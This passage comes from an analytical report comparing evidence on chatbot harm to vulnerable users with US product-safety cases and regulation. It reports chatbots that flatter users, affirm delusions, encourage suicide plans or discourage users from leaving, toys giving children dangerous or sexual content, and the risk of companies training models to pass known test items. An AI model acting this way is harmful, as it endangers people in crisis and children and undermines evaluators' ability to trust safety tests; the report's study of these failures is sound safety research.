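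These figures measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In a US government survey, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2022, before most people had heard of chatbots. That annual figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give an annual one, because a person in a long crisis may be counted in many different weeks. Many people with a plan will also never mention it to a chatbot.

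Small differences in measurement can also have a large effect on figures for events this rare, as OpenAI warned. Suppose software that looks for suicidal planning wrongly flags one in every 1,000 users who have no such plans. Out of a million users, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If it flagged 1,500 people in total, only about 500 of them would be planning suicide.

In January 2026 Anthropic researchers estimated, from about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a far-fetched belief. Anthropic counted conversations with this potential, while OpenAI counted weekly users with signs of psychosis, so the two figures can't show which chatbot is safer.

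Mengesha and colleagues report that Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, by May 2026, and that Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. Character.AI's teenage users are probably more relevant to the lawsuits than the average ChatGPT user, but OpenAI's percentages do not cover them.

### Studies of patients and users

Researchers outside the companies have started to look for harm in medical records. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have made their condition worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. Some other patients found chatbots helpful, for instance as companions.

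Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 0.07%, but the true rate of harm could be much higher, because patients appear in the search only if they mentioned a chatbot and someone wrote it down. It could also be lower, because patients who are becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about their delusions without the chatbot making the delusions worse. The study is useful mainly because its cases came from ordinary medical records, not from lawyers or journalists.

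Surveys can cover people who have never seen a psychiatrist. In January 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues reported a survey of about 20,800 American adults, roughly 10% of whom used generative AI every day. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than non-users, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and income. But because the survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, it can't show whether AI made people depressed or depressed people turned to AI.

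The second explanation is plausible. In an October 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. People who seek support are likely to be in worse health already, much as people who take painkillers have more pain than people who don't.

A cohort study, which follows the same people over time, can help separate the two explanations. In a study published in 2024, Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed about 3,800 Chinese adolescents twice. Teenagers with more mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, but dependence on AI in the first did not predict worse mental health later. This is some evidence that distress leads to heavy use. However, the study covered AI technology in general, mostly before companion chatbots became popular, and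 a survey of a few thousand teenagers could easily miss a severe effect on a handful of them.

### The data a proper study would need

A convincing study would have to connect what people did with a chatbot to what happened to them afterwards. Companies have the records of chatbot use, while hospitals and death registries have the records of illness, injury and death. An independent body could match the two sets by name and date of birth, remove the identities and let researchers analyse the result in a secure facility. Scandinavian countries already link health and death records in this way for other research.

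The company's records would need to show the technical details that a good incident report would give, such as the model version, as well as each user's age, when and for how long they used the chatbot, and whether the safety software had flagged anything. The study would also need to include people who stopped using the chatbot, because it would otherwise miss those who became too ill to continue. Researchers should state in advance which outcomes they will examine, since a search through hundreds of diagnoses would turn up some increases by chance.

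Hospital-treated self-harm is probably a better outcome to start with than death. Among one million adults with linked records, about 140 would die by suicide in a year, and a 10% increase would be only slightly larger than the typical chance variation. If 200 per 100,000 were treated in hospital for self-harm each year, the same million adults would have 2,000 such visits, and a 10% increase would be more than four times the typical variation. Comparing two groups would add some uncertainty, but an effect of that size should still be detectable.

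Finding a fair comparison is harder. One way is to check whether the same person is more likely to need emergency care in weeks of heavy chatbot use than in other weeks. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a family history of mental illness, but not for temporary problems, such as a bad week at home, that lead to both heavy use and self-harm.

Changes to the product offer a better comparison, because the company decides when they happen. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's own gradings that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October. If undesired replies cause self-harm, hospital visits for self-harm among people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT should have fallen after each change, compared with visits among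 people who use it only for work. Some users could still choose an older model after the default changed, and the most attached users may have been the most likely to do so, so researchers would need to know which model each person was using.

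## Laboratory tests and simulated conversations

A laboratory test can justify action before a product has hurt anybody, if products that fail the test are likely to cause injuries. Many rules for household goods work this way. If a product fails an inspector's test, nobody may sell it, however good its safety record. Researchers now do something similar with chatbots. They use a language model, the kind of program that underlies a chatbot, to play a user in distress, and then they grade the chatbot's replies.

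### Toys and hair dryers

One of the simplest American product safety tests uses a small cylinder with a sloping bottom, 1.25 inches wide and between 1 and 2.25 inches deep. Inspectors drop, twist, pull and squeeze a toy meant for children under three to see whether pieces come off. Federal rules ban the toy if it or any loose piece fits entirely inside the cylinder.

The cylinder is roughly the size of a young child's fully expanded throat, so an object that fits inside it could also block an airway. Researchers can check this size against records of choking deaths. In 1995 Frank Rimell and colleagues analysed 101 objects that had killed children and found that 14 met the standard for under-threes. The year before, Congress had set a larger minimum size for balls, because a ball slightly too wide for the cylinder can still seal a child's throat.

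The rule for hair dryers was also a response to deaths. A plugged-in dryer that falls into a bath can electrocute someone even if it is switched off, and in the early 1980s more than a dozen Americans a year died this way. Such deaths became rare after an industry standard required dryers to have a device, usually in the plug, that cuts the power when the dryer gets wet.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard List* now includes any hand-held dryer without this protection, along with certain children's jackets with drawstrings, so staff do not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Sellers must report listed products, the Commission can use its recall powers, and customs officers must refuse them entry. To list a product, the Commission has to determine that the dangerous feature is easy to observe, that a voluntary standard covers it, that the standard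 has been effective, and that most of the industry complies. A chatbot feature could not easily qualify, because no voluntary standard for chatbots has a record of preventing injuries.

### The party horns

In 1974 the Commission tried to ban party horns because a machine could bite through their plastic mouthpieces, leaving small pieces and sharp edges. Two manufacturers sued. The case, *Clever Idea Co., Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n* (1974), came before Judge Thomas Platt in the federal district court for eastern New York.

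The Commission had based its machine on the work of Wilton Krogman, an anthropologist who had measured how hard children aged three to six could bite. Many exceeded 100 pounds of force, but only for a fraction of a second. The machine took five seconds to reach 100 pounds and then held that force for ten more. Its metal strips also closed in a flat plane, unlike teeth. Krogman, a government witness, conceded that real teeth set in a moulded jaw might imitate a child's bite better.

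Platt doubted the machine for these reasons, and because the two companies had sold more than 60 million mouthpieces over almost 30 years without a known complaint. He blocked the ban with a preliminary injunction. His decision also depended on procedure, since the Commission had proposed the bite test in 1972 but never adopted it, and had not told the manufacturers it was using the test.

The sales record was weaker evidence than Platt thought. Most of the 60 million mouthpieces sold were older ones, and some of the newer ones broke at only 10 to 33 pounds, well within a child's ability. Parents also may not write to a manufacturer about a cut lip. But the Commission could have avoided much of the dispute by testing with something closer to a child's mouth.

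### Foam insulation and the 240 rats

Urea-formaldehyde foam was a cheap way to insulate existing houses. Installers pumped it into the walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas, most of it in the first few months. In April 1982 the Commission banned the foam from homes and schools because it believed the gas caused cancer and irritated the eyes, nose and throat.

The cancer finding combined measurements from houses with an experiment on rats. The Commission used formaldehyde readings from 1,164 insulated homes to calculate an average of 0.08 parts per million (ppm) over the nine years after installation. In 103 homes without the foam, the average was 0.03 ppm. In the experiment, 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer. Lower doses of 2.0 and 5.6 ppm did not produce a statistically significant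 number of cancers.

The rats that developed cancer had therefore breathed a concentration far above that in the average insulated home:

14.3 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 180 times higher

To estimate the risk at household levels, the Commission used a computer model, Global 79, which assumed that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero. The model predicted that a person who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years would have an extra cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million. The 51 was an upper limit, and the model gave no most likely value.

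The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). Chief Judge Charles Clark objected mainly to how the Commission had selected the homes it tested. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, yet the Commission had used them, rather than a random sample, to calculate the risk in an average home.

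Canadian data in the same case show how much this can matter. The average was 0.054 ppm in insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries, 0.040 in randomly chosen insulated homes, and 0.034 in homes without the foam. The foam appeared to add 0.020 ppm in the first group but only 0.006 in the second, so relying on the first would exaggerate its contribution more than threefold. The Commission fairly objected that the Canadians had ignored the age of the foam, but it had no better sample.

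Laboratory tests did not supply the missing evidence. Researchers had measured the gas from nine foam panels after storing them under black plastic in an open carport for nine to twelve months. The court thought those conditions resembled a house without heating or air conditioning. Two of the panels also gave off enough gas to raise the average from 0.07 to 0.13 ppm.

Clark also thought that 240 rats were too few for a precise estimate, and that 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have changed the prediction drastically. This is the least convincing part of his opinion. The typical chance variation in an experiment of that size is much smaller than 20:

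√(240 × 0.43 × 0.57) ≈ 8 rats

A much larger uncertainty was whether cancers at 14.3 ppm indicated anything about the risk at 0.08 ppm. Clark called the model's assumption about low doses controversial but did not rule on it.

The industry cited eleven studies covering about 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. The Fifth Circuit agreed with the Commission that these studies could not rule out the predicted risk. That risk was 51 extra cancers per million people, or about half a case among 10,000.

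The finding on irritation failed because the Commission had not shown how common the problem was. It had investigated 350 homes whose occupants reported symptoms, which often began right after installation and faded when they left the house. Clark accepted that the complaints pointed to a real problem, but he valued the only estimate of likelihood at "exactly nothing". It came from a scientific committee, which thought that somewhat less than 20% of people might react at 0.25 ppm, about three times the average level in insulated homes. The committee did not say whether the reaction would be mild or severe.

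In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans. The Commission had been right that the gas was hazardous, but it still had not shown how much risk the foam added in an ordinary home.

### Testing chatbots with simulated suicidal users

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, worked with the research organisation FAR.AI on the broadest recent test of companion chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six products, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Because the study tested three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"), it covered eight configurations in all.

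The team wrote six fictional users, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, based on clinical research into suicide. Each had two versions. In one, the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other the person was planning suicide. A language model played the user for 20 turns, and the team kept ten conversations for each combination:

8 configurations × 6 users × 2 stages × 10 conversations = 960

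Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then graded every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as encouraging a harmful plan, confirming hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people, and seven protective ones, such as referring the user to a crisis service. One reply could count towards several behaviours.

| Configuration | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours | Average number per conversation (rounded) |
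|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4–5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

Even the two best models behaved harmfully at least once in almost half of their conversations. The companion apps became much worse when the user had a plan. In 170 of their 240 conversations at that stage, they glorified suicide, encouraged the user to go further or gave harmful information. GPT-5.5 improved at the same stage, perhaps because explicit danger is easier to detect.

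Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply. xAI's chatbot Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully at least five times in most of them. A regulator should therefore not accept a company's detection rate as proof of safety.

The scores depend on GPT-5.4 grading the transcripts correctly. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that review didn't test how GPT-5.4 applied them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single grading model may favour some companies' models. GPT-5.4 rated another OpenAI model as one of the safest, though it rated Anthropic's Claude safer. Counting behaviours also gives a reply that discourages someone from seeing friends the same weight as one that helps with a suicide plan. A regulator would want to count the most serious replies separately and have clinicians read them.

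### Testing how chatbots respond to delusions

A smaller Princeton University study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), compared testing ChatGPT through its public website with testing through an application programming interface (API). Most researchers use an API, which lets software send messages to a model automatically.

The researchers started with 14 opening messages, whose content included signs of mania, delusions of grandeur and conspiracy theories about vaccines. A language model then played the user in 20-turn conversations with two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, each tested both on the website and through the API. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Student research assistants copied the messages for the website conversations by hand, and two people graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery, pushing back, and treating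 a delusion as true.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as the newer GPT-5. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply and rarely pushed back. The two versions referred users to outside help at similar overall rates, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. GPT-5's timing is probably safer, because a user who is still talking about a delusion after 20 turns is likely to need help more.

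Tests through the API gave misleading results. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5, however, looked somewhat better through the API. OpenAI offers these API versions so that developers can examine the models used in ChatGPT, and a regulator might reasonably have assumed that the results would match.

The graders often disagreed about individual behaviours, with a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used. Still, a court would probably want grading rules that two trained people apply in much the same way.

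*DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test built from real users' conversations with chatbots. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones, larger models than smaller ones, or models that reason before answering than those that don't. A company therefore cannot rely on its next model to remove the problem by itself.

### Talking toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, has checked toys for hazards every year for decades, and in 2025 it added toys containing chatbots. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) covers four such toys, but the team could test only three. The fourth could not stay connected to the internet for long enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

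Minnis (2025), in *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys*, reported that all three toys told the testers where to find dangerous household objects. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that one toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not raised. Had the adult testers raised those ideas, a manufacturer could argue that they had led the toy into the subject. Two of the toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving.

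The maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, suspended sales after the report, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Unsafe Toys* (2025). After the bear returned to the market, PIRG tested it again and found that it behaved differently. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* says the bear still explained how to light a match and defined a sexual term.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested three AI toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its *AI Toys* (2026) rated such toys an "unacceptable" risk. Common Sense Media reports that 27% of replies across its toy tests were unsuitable for children. The testers chose the questions, so a child asking for a bedtime story would probably get unsuitable replies less often.

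PIRG's 2026 report had a much larger effect. PIRG again found toys that discussed sexual topics and told users where to find kitchen knives (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). In its own test, NBC News got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. By 20 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*).

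All three retailers then went further and stopped selling new AI toys for children (Wingfield, 2026, *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*). Amazon now requires brands to get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but it has not explained how approval will work (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The children's advocacy group Fairplay said that a few toys had been missed and that AI companions for adults were still on sale. eBay had not followed the three retailers by early December.

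The retailers acted without an injury count. They did not need substantial evidence, because a shop can drop a product over bad publicity. The tests were enough for that decision, since a few recorded conversations can prove that a toy is capable of saying something, but they do not show how often a child playing normally would hear it.

### What the standard tests leave out

Companies and researchers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or conversations. Jiao and colleagues, who compiled the 1,331 incidents involving children, argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. They attributed 779 of the incidents mainly to how people had deployed, designed or supervised the system, and only 196 mainly to the model's technical behaviour.

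They did not check which models had passed which benchmarks, and their coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure. But their examples make the argument plausible. Another company can turn a well-tested model into a companion app whose only age check is asking for a date of birth. A child may also come to depend on a chatbot over several weeks without any reply breaking the rules, and a benchmark that grades replies one at a time would miss this.

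Some dangers are missing from the benchmarks. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 sets of safety categories, including several designed for children. They could classify 144 of the 174 categories. Of these, 104 concerned what the model says, 25 concerned what the user intends, and 15 concerned the user's own situation or the system's effect on the user. None covered a child who reveals that another person is hurting them.

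They then wrote five messages based on research into how children disclose abuse, and sent each one to six chatbots. In one message, a child asking for help with homework mentions an injury caused by an adult at home. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that trained interviewers use to let a child say more. But all six chatbots recognised the danger when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret.

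Thirty replies are too few to rank the chatbots. The missing category matters more, because a company could score perfectly on all 17 systems without being tested on this situation. Adding a category would be easier than deciding on the right response. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. Egal and Taskin also point out that alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser.

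### Would these tests survive the Gulf South objections?

If the Commission had authority over companion chatbots and used the Singapore results to justify a rule, the companies would probably first object to the choice of simulated users. All six were suicidal, just as most of the homes in the foam case belonged to people who had complained. This would be a flaw if the Commission applied the results to all users, most of whom are not suicidal, but not if it claimed only that the apps respond badly to people in crisis.

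The companies could also argue that real people in crisis behave differently from simulated users. Kirgis and colleagues had not calibrated their simulated user against real conversations. In one test, it kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and the chatbot went along with this. Using real transcripts would help, but a user's next message responds to what the original chatbot wrote, so it may make no sense after a different reply. The best evidence would probably combine simulations with a random sample of real conversations, which only the companies have.

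Chance is a smaller problem. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, but the Singapore team ran 120 conversations with each configuration. If those conversations were independent, the margin of error would put Claude's rate at roughly 6% to 17% and Grok's at 75% to 88%, so luck cannot explain the difference. But ten conversations with the same fictional teenager reveal little about other teenagers, so adding more fictional users would help more than repeating conversations with the same ones. Chance matters more in the toy tests. If a toy says something dangerous in 1% of conversations, a tester who runs ten has about a 90% chance of missing it.

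The length of a test matters for the same reason. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* turns is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 1% for a single question, 18% for 20 turns and 87% for 200. The real figures may be worse, because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises many existing tests because they cannot detect gradual deterioration. Even 20 turns is short compared with the conversations in the lawsuits, some of which lasted for months. The tests probably err in the companies' favour, so their inaccuracy is a poor argument against a rule.

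Product updates are a more serious problem. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those from August, using the same 14 opening messages. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The Singapore team likewise describes its findings as a snapshot, since companion apps change without public version numbers. A company could tell a court that the dangerous product no longer existed, and the court might be unable to check.

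A rule could deal with updates by making the test the requirement, as the small-parts rule does. The Commission does not need to know how many toys on sale today would fail the cylinder test, because each new toy has to pass it. Similarly, each new version of a chatbot would have to pass a test before release, conducted on the same website or app that people use. Inspectors would need to repeat the test without warning and keep some of the test conversations secret, or companies could train their models to pass those conversations.

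A test of this kind still needs a proven link to injury, which is where the chatbot evidence is weakest. The cylinder imitates a throat, and regulators know what happens when an object blocks one. Nobody knows how often a harmful reply leads to self-harm. To estimate the benefit of a rule, the Commission would need three numbers:

injuries caused = conversations with people in crisis × share with a harmful reply × chance that the reply leads to an injury

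Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimates for the first two imply about 4 million bad responses in the United States in 2025. If one in 10,000 led to an injury that would not otherwise have happened, there would be 400 such injuries a year, compared with four if the rate were one in a million. The Fifth Circuit held that an agency must predict the likelihood of injury at least in general terms, and a hundredfold range would probably not be enough to support a ban.

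A narrow requirement that chatbots not help with a suicide plan a user has described would be easier to defend. Such help could plainly contribute to a death, and preventing it would deprive the user of nothing of value. In the bicycle case, the court accepted a requirement for strong chains on similar reasoning, without any record of injuries. Regulators would need much better evidence to act on flattery and emotional dependence, because users may value a warm chatbot and the link between warmth and injury is less direct and less certain.

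## Evidence of foreseeable misuse and of whether warnings work

A chatbot company can answer a bad test result by pointing out that its terms of use forbid what the tester did. Makers of physical goods have made the same argument for decades, with mixed success. The outcome depends largely on how predictable the misuse was and whether the product's design contributed to it.

### What counts as foreseeable misuse

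Intended use is what the maker designs and sells a product for. Foreseeable misuse is a departure from that use that the maker could reasonably expect of ordinary people. CPSC considers misuse and its foreseeability when deciding whether a product has a defect, alongside factors such as the product's usefulness and how obvious the danger is. In its 2017 decision in the Zen Magnets recall case, the Commission held that foreseeable misuse alone can make a product defective, even if nobody would get hurt using it properly.

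The EU's General Product Safety Regulation similarly treats a product as safe only if its risks are minimal and acceptable under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", including how long people actually use it. Authorities must also consider children and other vulnerable consumers.

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A company's advertising helps determine the intended purpose, so a company that promotes a chatbot as a friend would struggle to argue that using it as one is misuse. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess such misuse, but most general-purpose and companion chatbots fall outside that category.

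None of these laws sets a precise boundary between foreseeable misuse and reckless abuse. In the truck wheel case, General Motors was responsible for ordinary overloading but not for gross abuse. On that reasoning, entering a false date of birth to open a chatbot account is foreseeable misuse when a 12-year-old does it, while an adult's spending hours defeating one safeguard after another is closer to gross abuse.

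### The Leachco infant lounger

Leachco, an Oklahoma company, sold about 180,000 Podsters between 2009 and 2022. The Podster is a soft lounger with raised, padded sides that holds a young baby on its back at an incline. Leachco never advertised it for sleep. It warned buyers not to let babies sleep in it, to supervise them at all times, and to keep the lounger on the floor and out of cribs and beds.

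Three babies died after caregivers ignored those warnings. Staff at an Alabama day care centre put a four-month-old boy on a Podster in a crib with a bottle and left him unattended. In Texas, parents put their 17-day-old daughter to sleep on a Podster between them in their bed. At a home day care in Virginia, a caregiver used a Podster to prop up a congested three-month-old girl, who then slept alone for 45 minutes. The medical examiner attributed the Alabama death to complications of asphyxia, but the findings in the other two deaths were less definite.

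The Commission warned the public in January 2022 and filed a complaint the next month to force Leachco to notify buyers and refund them. Its main technical witness was Erin Mannen, a biomechanical engineer at Boise State University, who had tested ten Podsters with jointed models and weighted dolls. The lounger bent a model's trunk 32% to 49% more than a firm crib mattress did, and such bending can restrict breathing. The padding failed her firmness test and let through about a tenth of the recommended airflow. Carbon dioxide rebreathing was nearly 2.5 times as high as on the mattress. She concluded that the shape could help a baby roll over before the baby could do so on a flat surface, and then make rolling back harder.

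Mannen had not tested the Podster with live babies and had never seen a baby slide into the slumped position she modelled. Leachco's expert, Peggy Shibata, criticised the models on grounds like these but had run no tests of her own.

Celestine Kish, a psychologist at the CPSC, gave evidence that babies of that age sleep 16 or 17 hours a day, so many would fall asleep on a lounger, and an exhausted parent might not want to move them. She found 24 images of the product on Instagram, and only six showed proper use. Hundreds of Amazon reviews mentioned sleep. One parent knew about the warning but trusted other buyers' reviews more. Jamie Leach, who designed the lounger, knew that her daughter had let Leach's granddaughter sleep on it.

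### Why the judge refused a recall

Michael Young, an administrative law judge, ruled for Leachco in July 2024. Young (2024), in *Memorandum Opinion and Initial Order Denying Relief Sought in the Complaint*, accepted that caregivers would foreseeably let babies sleep on the Podster and that a baby could suffocate. But he wanted evidence that something distinctive about the design contributed to the danger.

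The Commission had compared the Podster with flat crib mattresses and with inclined products sold for sleep, but not with other loungers. None of its witnesses had proposed a safer lounger. Photographs from the Texas home showed at least three other infant products, so the parents might have taken one of those into bed instead.

Young contrasted this with two earlier cases. Zen's magnets were small, strong and easy to swallow, which is why they injured children. An electric probe for driving earthworms out of the ground had bare metal parts that could electrocute the user, and 28 people had died using similar devices. In both cases, a particular feature of the product caused the harm. He reasoned that the babies had died in sleeping arrangements that would have been unsafe even without a Podster.

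Kish had also testified that no warning could have made the Podster safe, so Young gave no weight to the flaws Kish had found in Leachco's labels, such as small black print. That is a logical way to treat the labels, but a danger that no warning can prevent is a reason to change the design. The Commission's main difficulty was that it had no better design to offer.

Young's last main argument was that many more babies would have died if misuse had been as common as Kish believed and as dangerous as Mannen believed. Caregivers had probably placed babies on Podsters tens of millions of times.

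Most of those babies were presumably awake or supervised, so the total reveals little about unsupervised sleep. A better comparison is with how often babies die asleep anyway. With about 90 sudden unexpected deaths per 100,000 babies in their first year, and perhaps five sleeps a day, the background rate is roughly one death in 2 million sleeps. Nobody knows how often babies slept unsupervised on Podsters, but suppose it was 20 times for each one sold:

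180,000 × 20 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 1.8 deaths expected by coincidence

If the lounger doubled the risk, the expected number of deaths would be 3.6. The three known deaths are consistent with either figure. Young was right that the Commission had not proved a substantial risk, but he went too far in concluding that the product's history refuted the Commission's experts.

### What the Commission and the courts did next

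The agency's lawyers appealed to the Commission, where the case remained pending throughout 2025. On 16 March 2026 the Commission, by then down to one member, threw out Young's decision and dismissed its own complaint. CPSC's *Order Vacating Initial Decision, Dismissing Complaint* (2026) reached no conclusion on the merits and declared that Young's decision was not a precedent.

The CPSC gave practical reasons. Its October 2024 safety standard for infant support cushions, which includes firmness requirements and a maximum incline of 10 degrees, would apply to any new Podster. Leachco had stopped selling the product, and most of the babies had outgrown it. Nobody knew how many Podsters were still in use, so a refund offer might do little good. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism* (2026) describes the outcome as more a "pragmatic pivot" than a victory for any party.

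The federal courts did not decide the misuse question either, because Leachco's suit challenged the constitutionality of the agency's in-house hearings. According to Morrison Foerster's *Administrative Judge Sides with Leachco in Action Against CPSC*, a judge refused to halt the proceedings in November 2022 and the Tenth Circuit affirmed in June 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025. The Commission's view in the Zen Magnets case, that foreseeable misuse can be enough, therefore still stands, but foreseeable misuse remains hard to prove in practice for a product like the Podster.

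The new standard avoids much of that problem. The Commission could justify it by pooling at least 124 non-fatal incidents and dozens of deaths from a whole category of cushions, without showing that one brand was worse than the rest. A standard also simplifies enforcement. When CPSC (2026) told parents to stop using another lounger, the Aila+Aiden, it cited a violation of the mandatory standard for infant sleep products. With a standard for companion chatbots, a regulator would not have to prove a separate case about misuse against each app.

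### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot could steer a car and control its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. Tesla told drivers this in its manuals and on the dashboard. The US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still counted drivers' inattention against the design. It had warned manufacturers in 2016 that a system might pose an unreasonable risk if it let drivers give up control without adequately accounting for foreseeable distraction.

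NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it finished in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 59 crashes, investigators found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

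The agency concluded that Autopilot made it easy for drivers to stop paying attention and did too little to check on them. It also thought the name might lead people to overestimate what the system could do. After comparing Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems, it called Tesla an "industry outlier".

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023. The 211 crashes involved about one death for every 145,000 of those cars, compared with one known death for every 60,000 Podsters. NHTSA still had a better case than the Commission had against Leachco, because it had crash logs and could point to competitors who monitored drivers more closely. The Commission had neither kind of evidence. But Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis, so no court tested that analysis. Tesla has long argued that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on, although drivers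 use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter attention checks. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of it. That inquiry was still open at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States.

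In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash to the driver, who had been reaching for his dropped phone, and 33% to Tesla. A regulator seeking a recall would not have to divide the blame.

### Why warnings come last

Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard through design first. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the user, and they rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. Kish called warnings "the last step in the hierarchy of hazard control". The AI Act sets the same order for high-risk systems. Makers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and provide information and training.

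Warnings come last because they fail if the user drops out at any stage:

share protected = notice the warning × understand it × believe it × act on it

If 80% of people get through each of the four stages, only about 41% end up protected. The last stage, complying with the warning, depends heavily on how much effort it takes. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Wogalter and colleagues, people mixing chemicals read a warning to wear protective equipment. When the equipment was at hand, 73% put it on, compared with 17% when they had to go and get it. A 1997 review of such experiments by Eli Cox and colleagues found that warnings make behaviour safer on average, though the size of the effect varies widely.

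Advice about infant sleep follows the same pattern. Laying a baby on its back takes parents little effort, and many American parents started doing it after a public campaign in the 1990s. Young credits official advice with a fall of nearly 75% in sudden infant deaths between 1992 and 2019. That figure matches the fall in diagnoses of sudden infant death syndrome, part of which came from doctors classifying deaths differently. The fall in all sudden unexpected infant deaths was smaller but still large, at about 40% between 1990 and 2019.

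Moving a baby who has finally fallen asleep is hard for an exhausted parent. In a study Kish cited, seven mothers discussed why parents don't follow safe sleep advice, and one reason was desperation for sleep. A larger study in 2019 found that caregivers seldom read warning labels and thought they were all the same or were there to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

*Paternalism and Product Safety*, published by Leachco's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, attributes an average of 82% of crib deaths from 2002 to 2021 to misuse, such as adding pillows and blankets, and argues that the CPSC should spend more on educating parents. It also suggests that parents may take less care if they expect the government to remove every danger. That is possible, but the misuse figures do not show it. As cribs become safer, misuse accounts for a larger share of deaths even if it causes no more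 of them than before. A high share also does not show that education is the best way to prevent these deaths.

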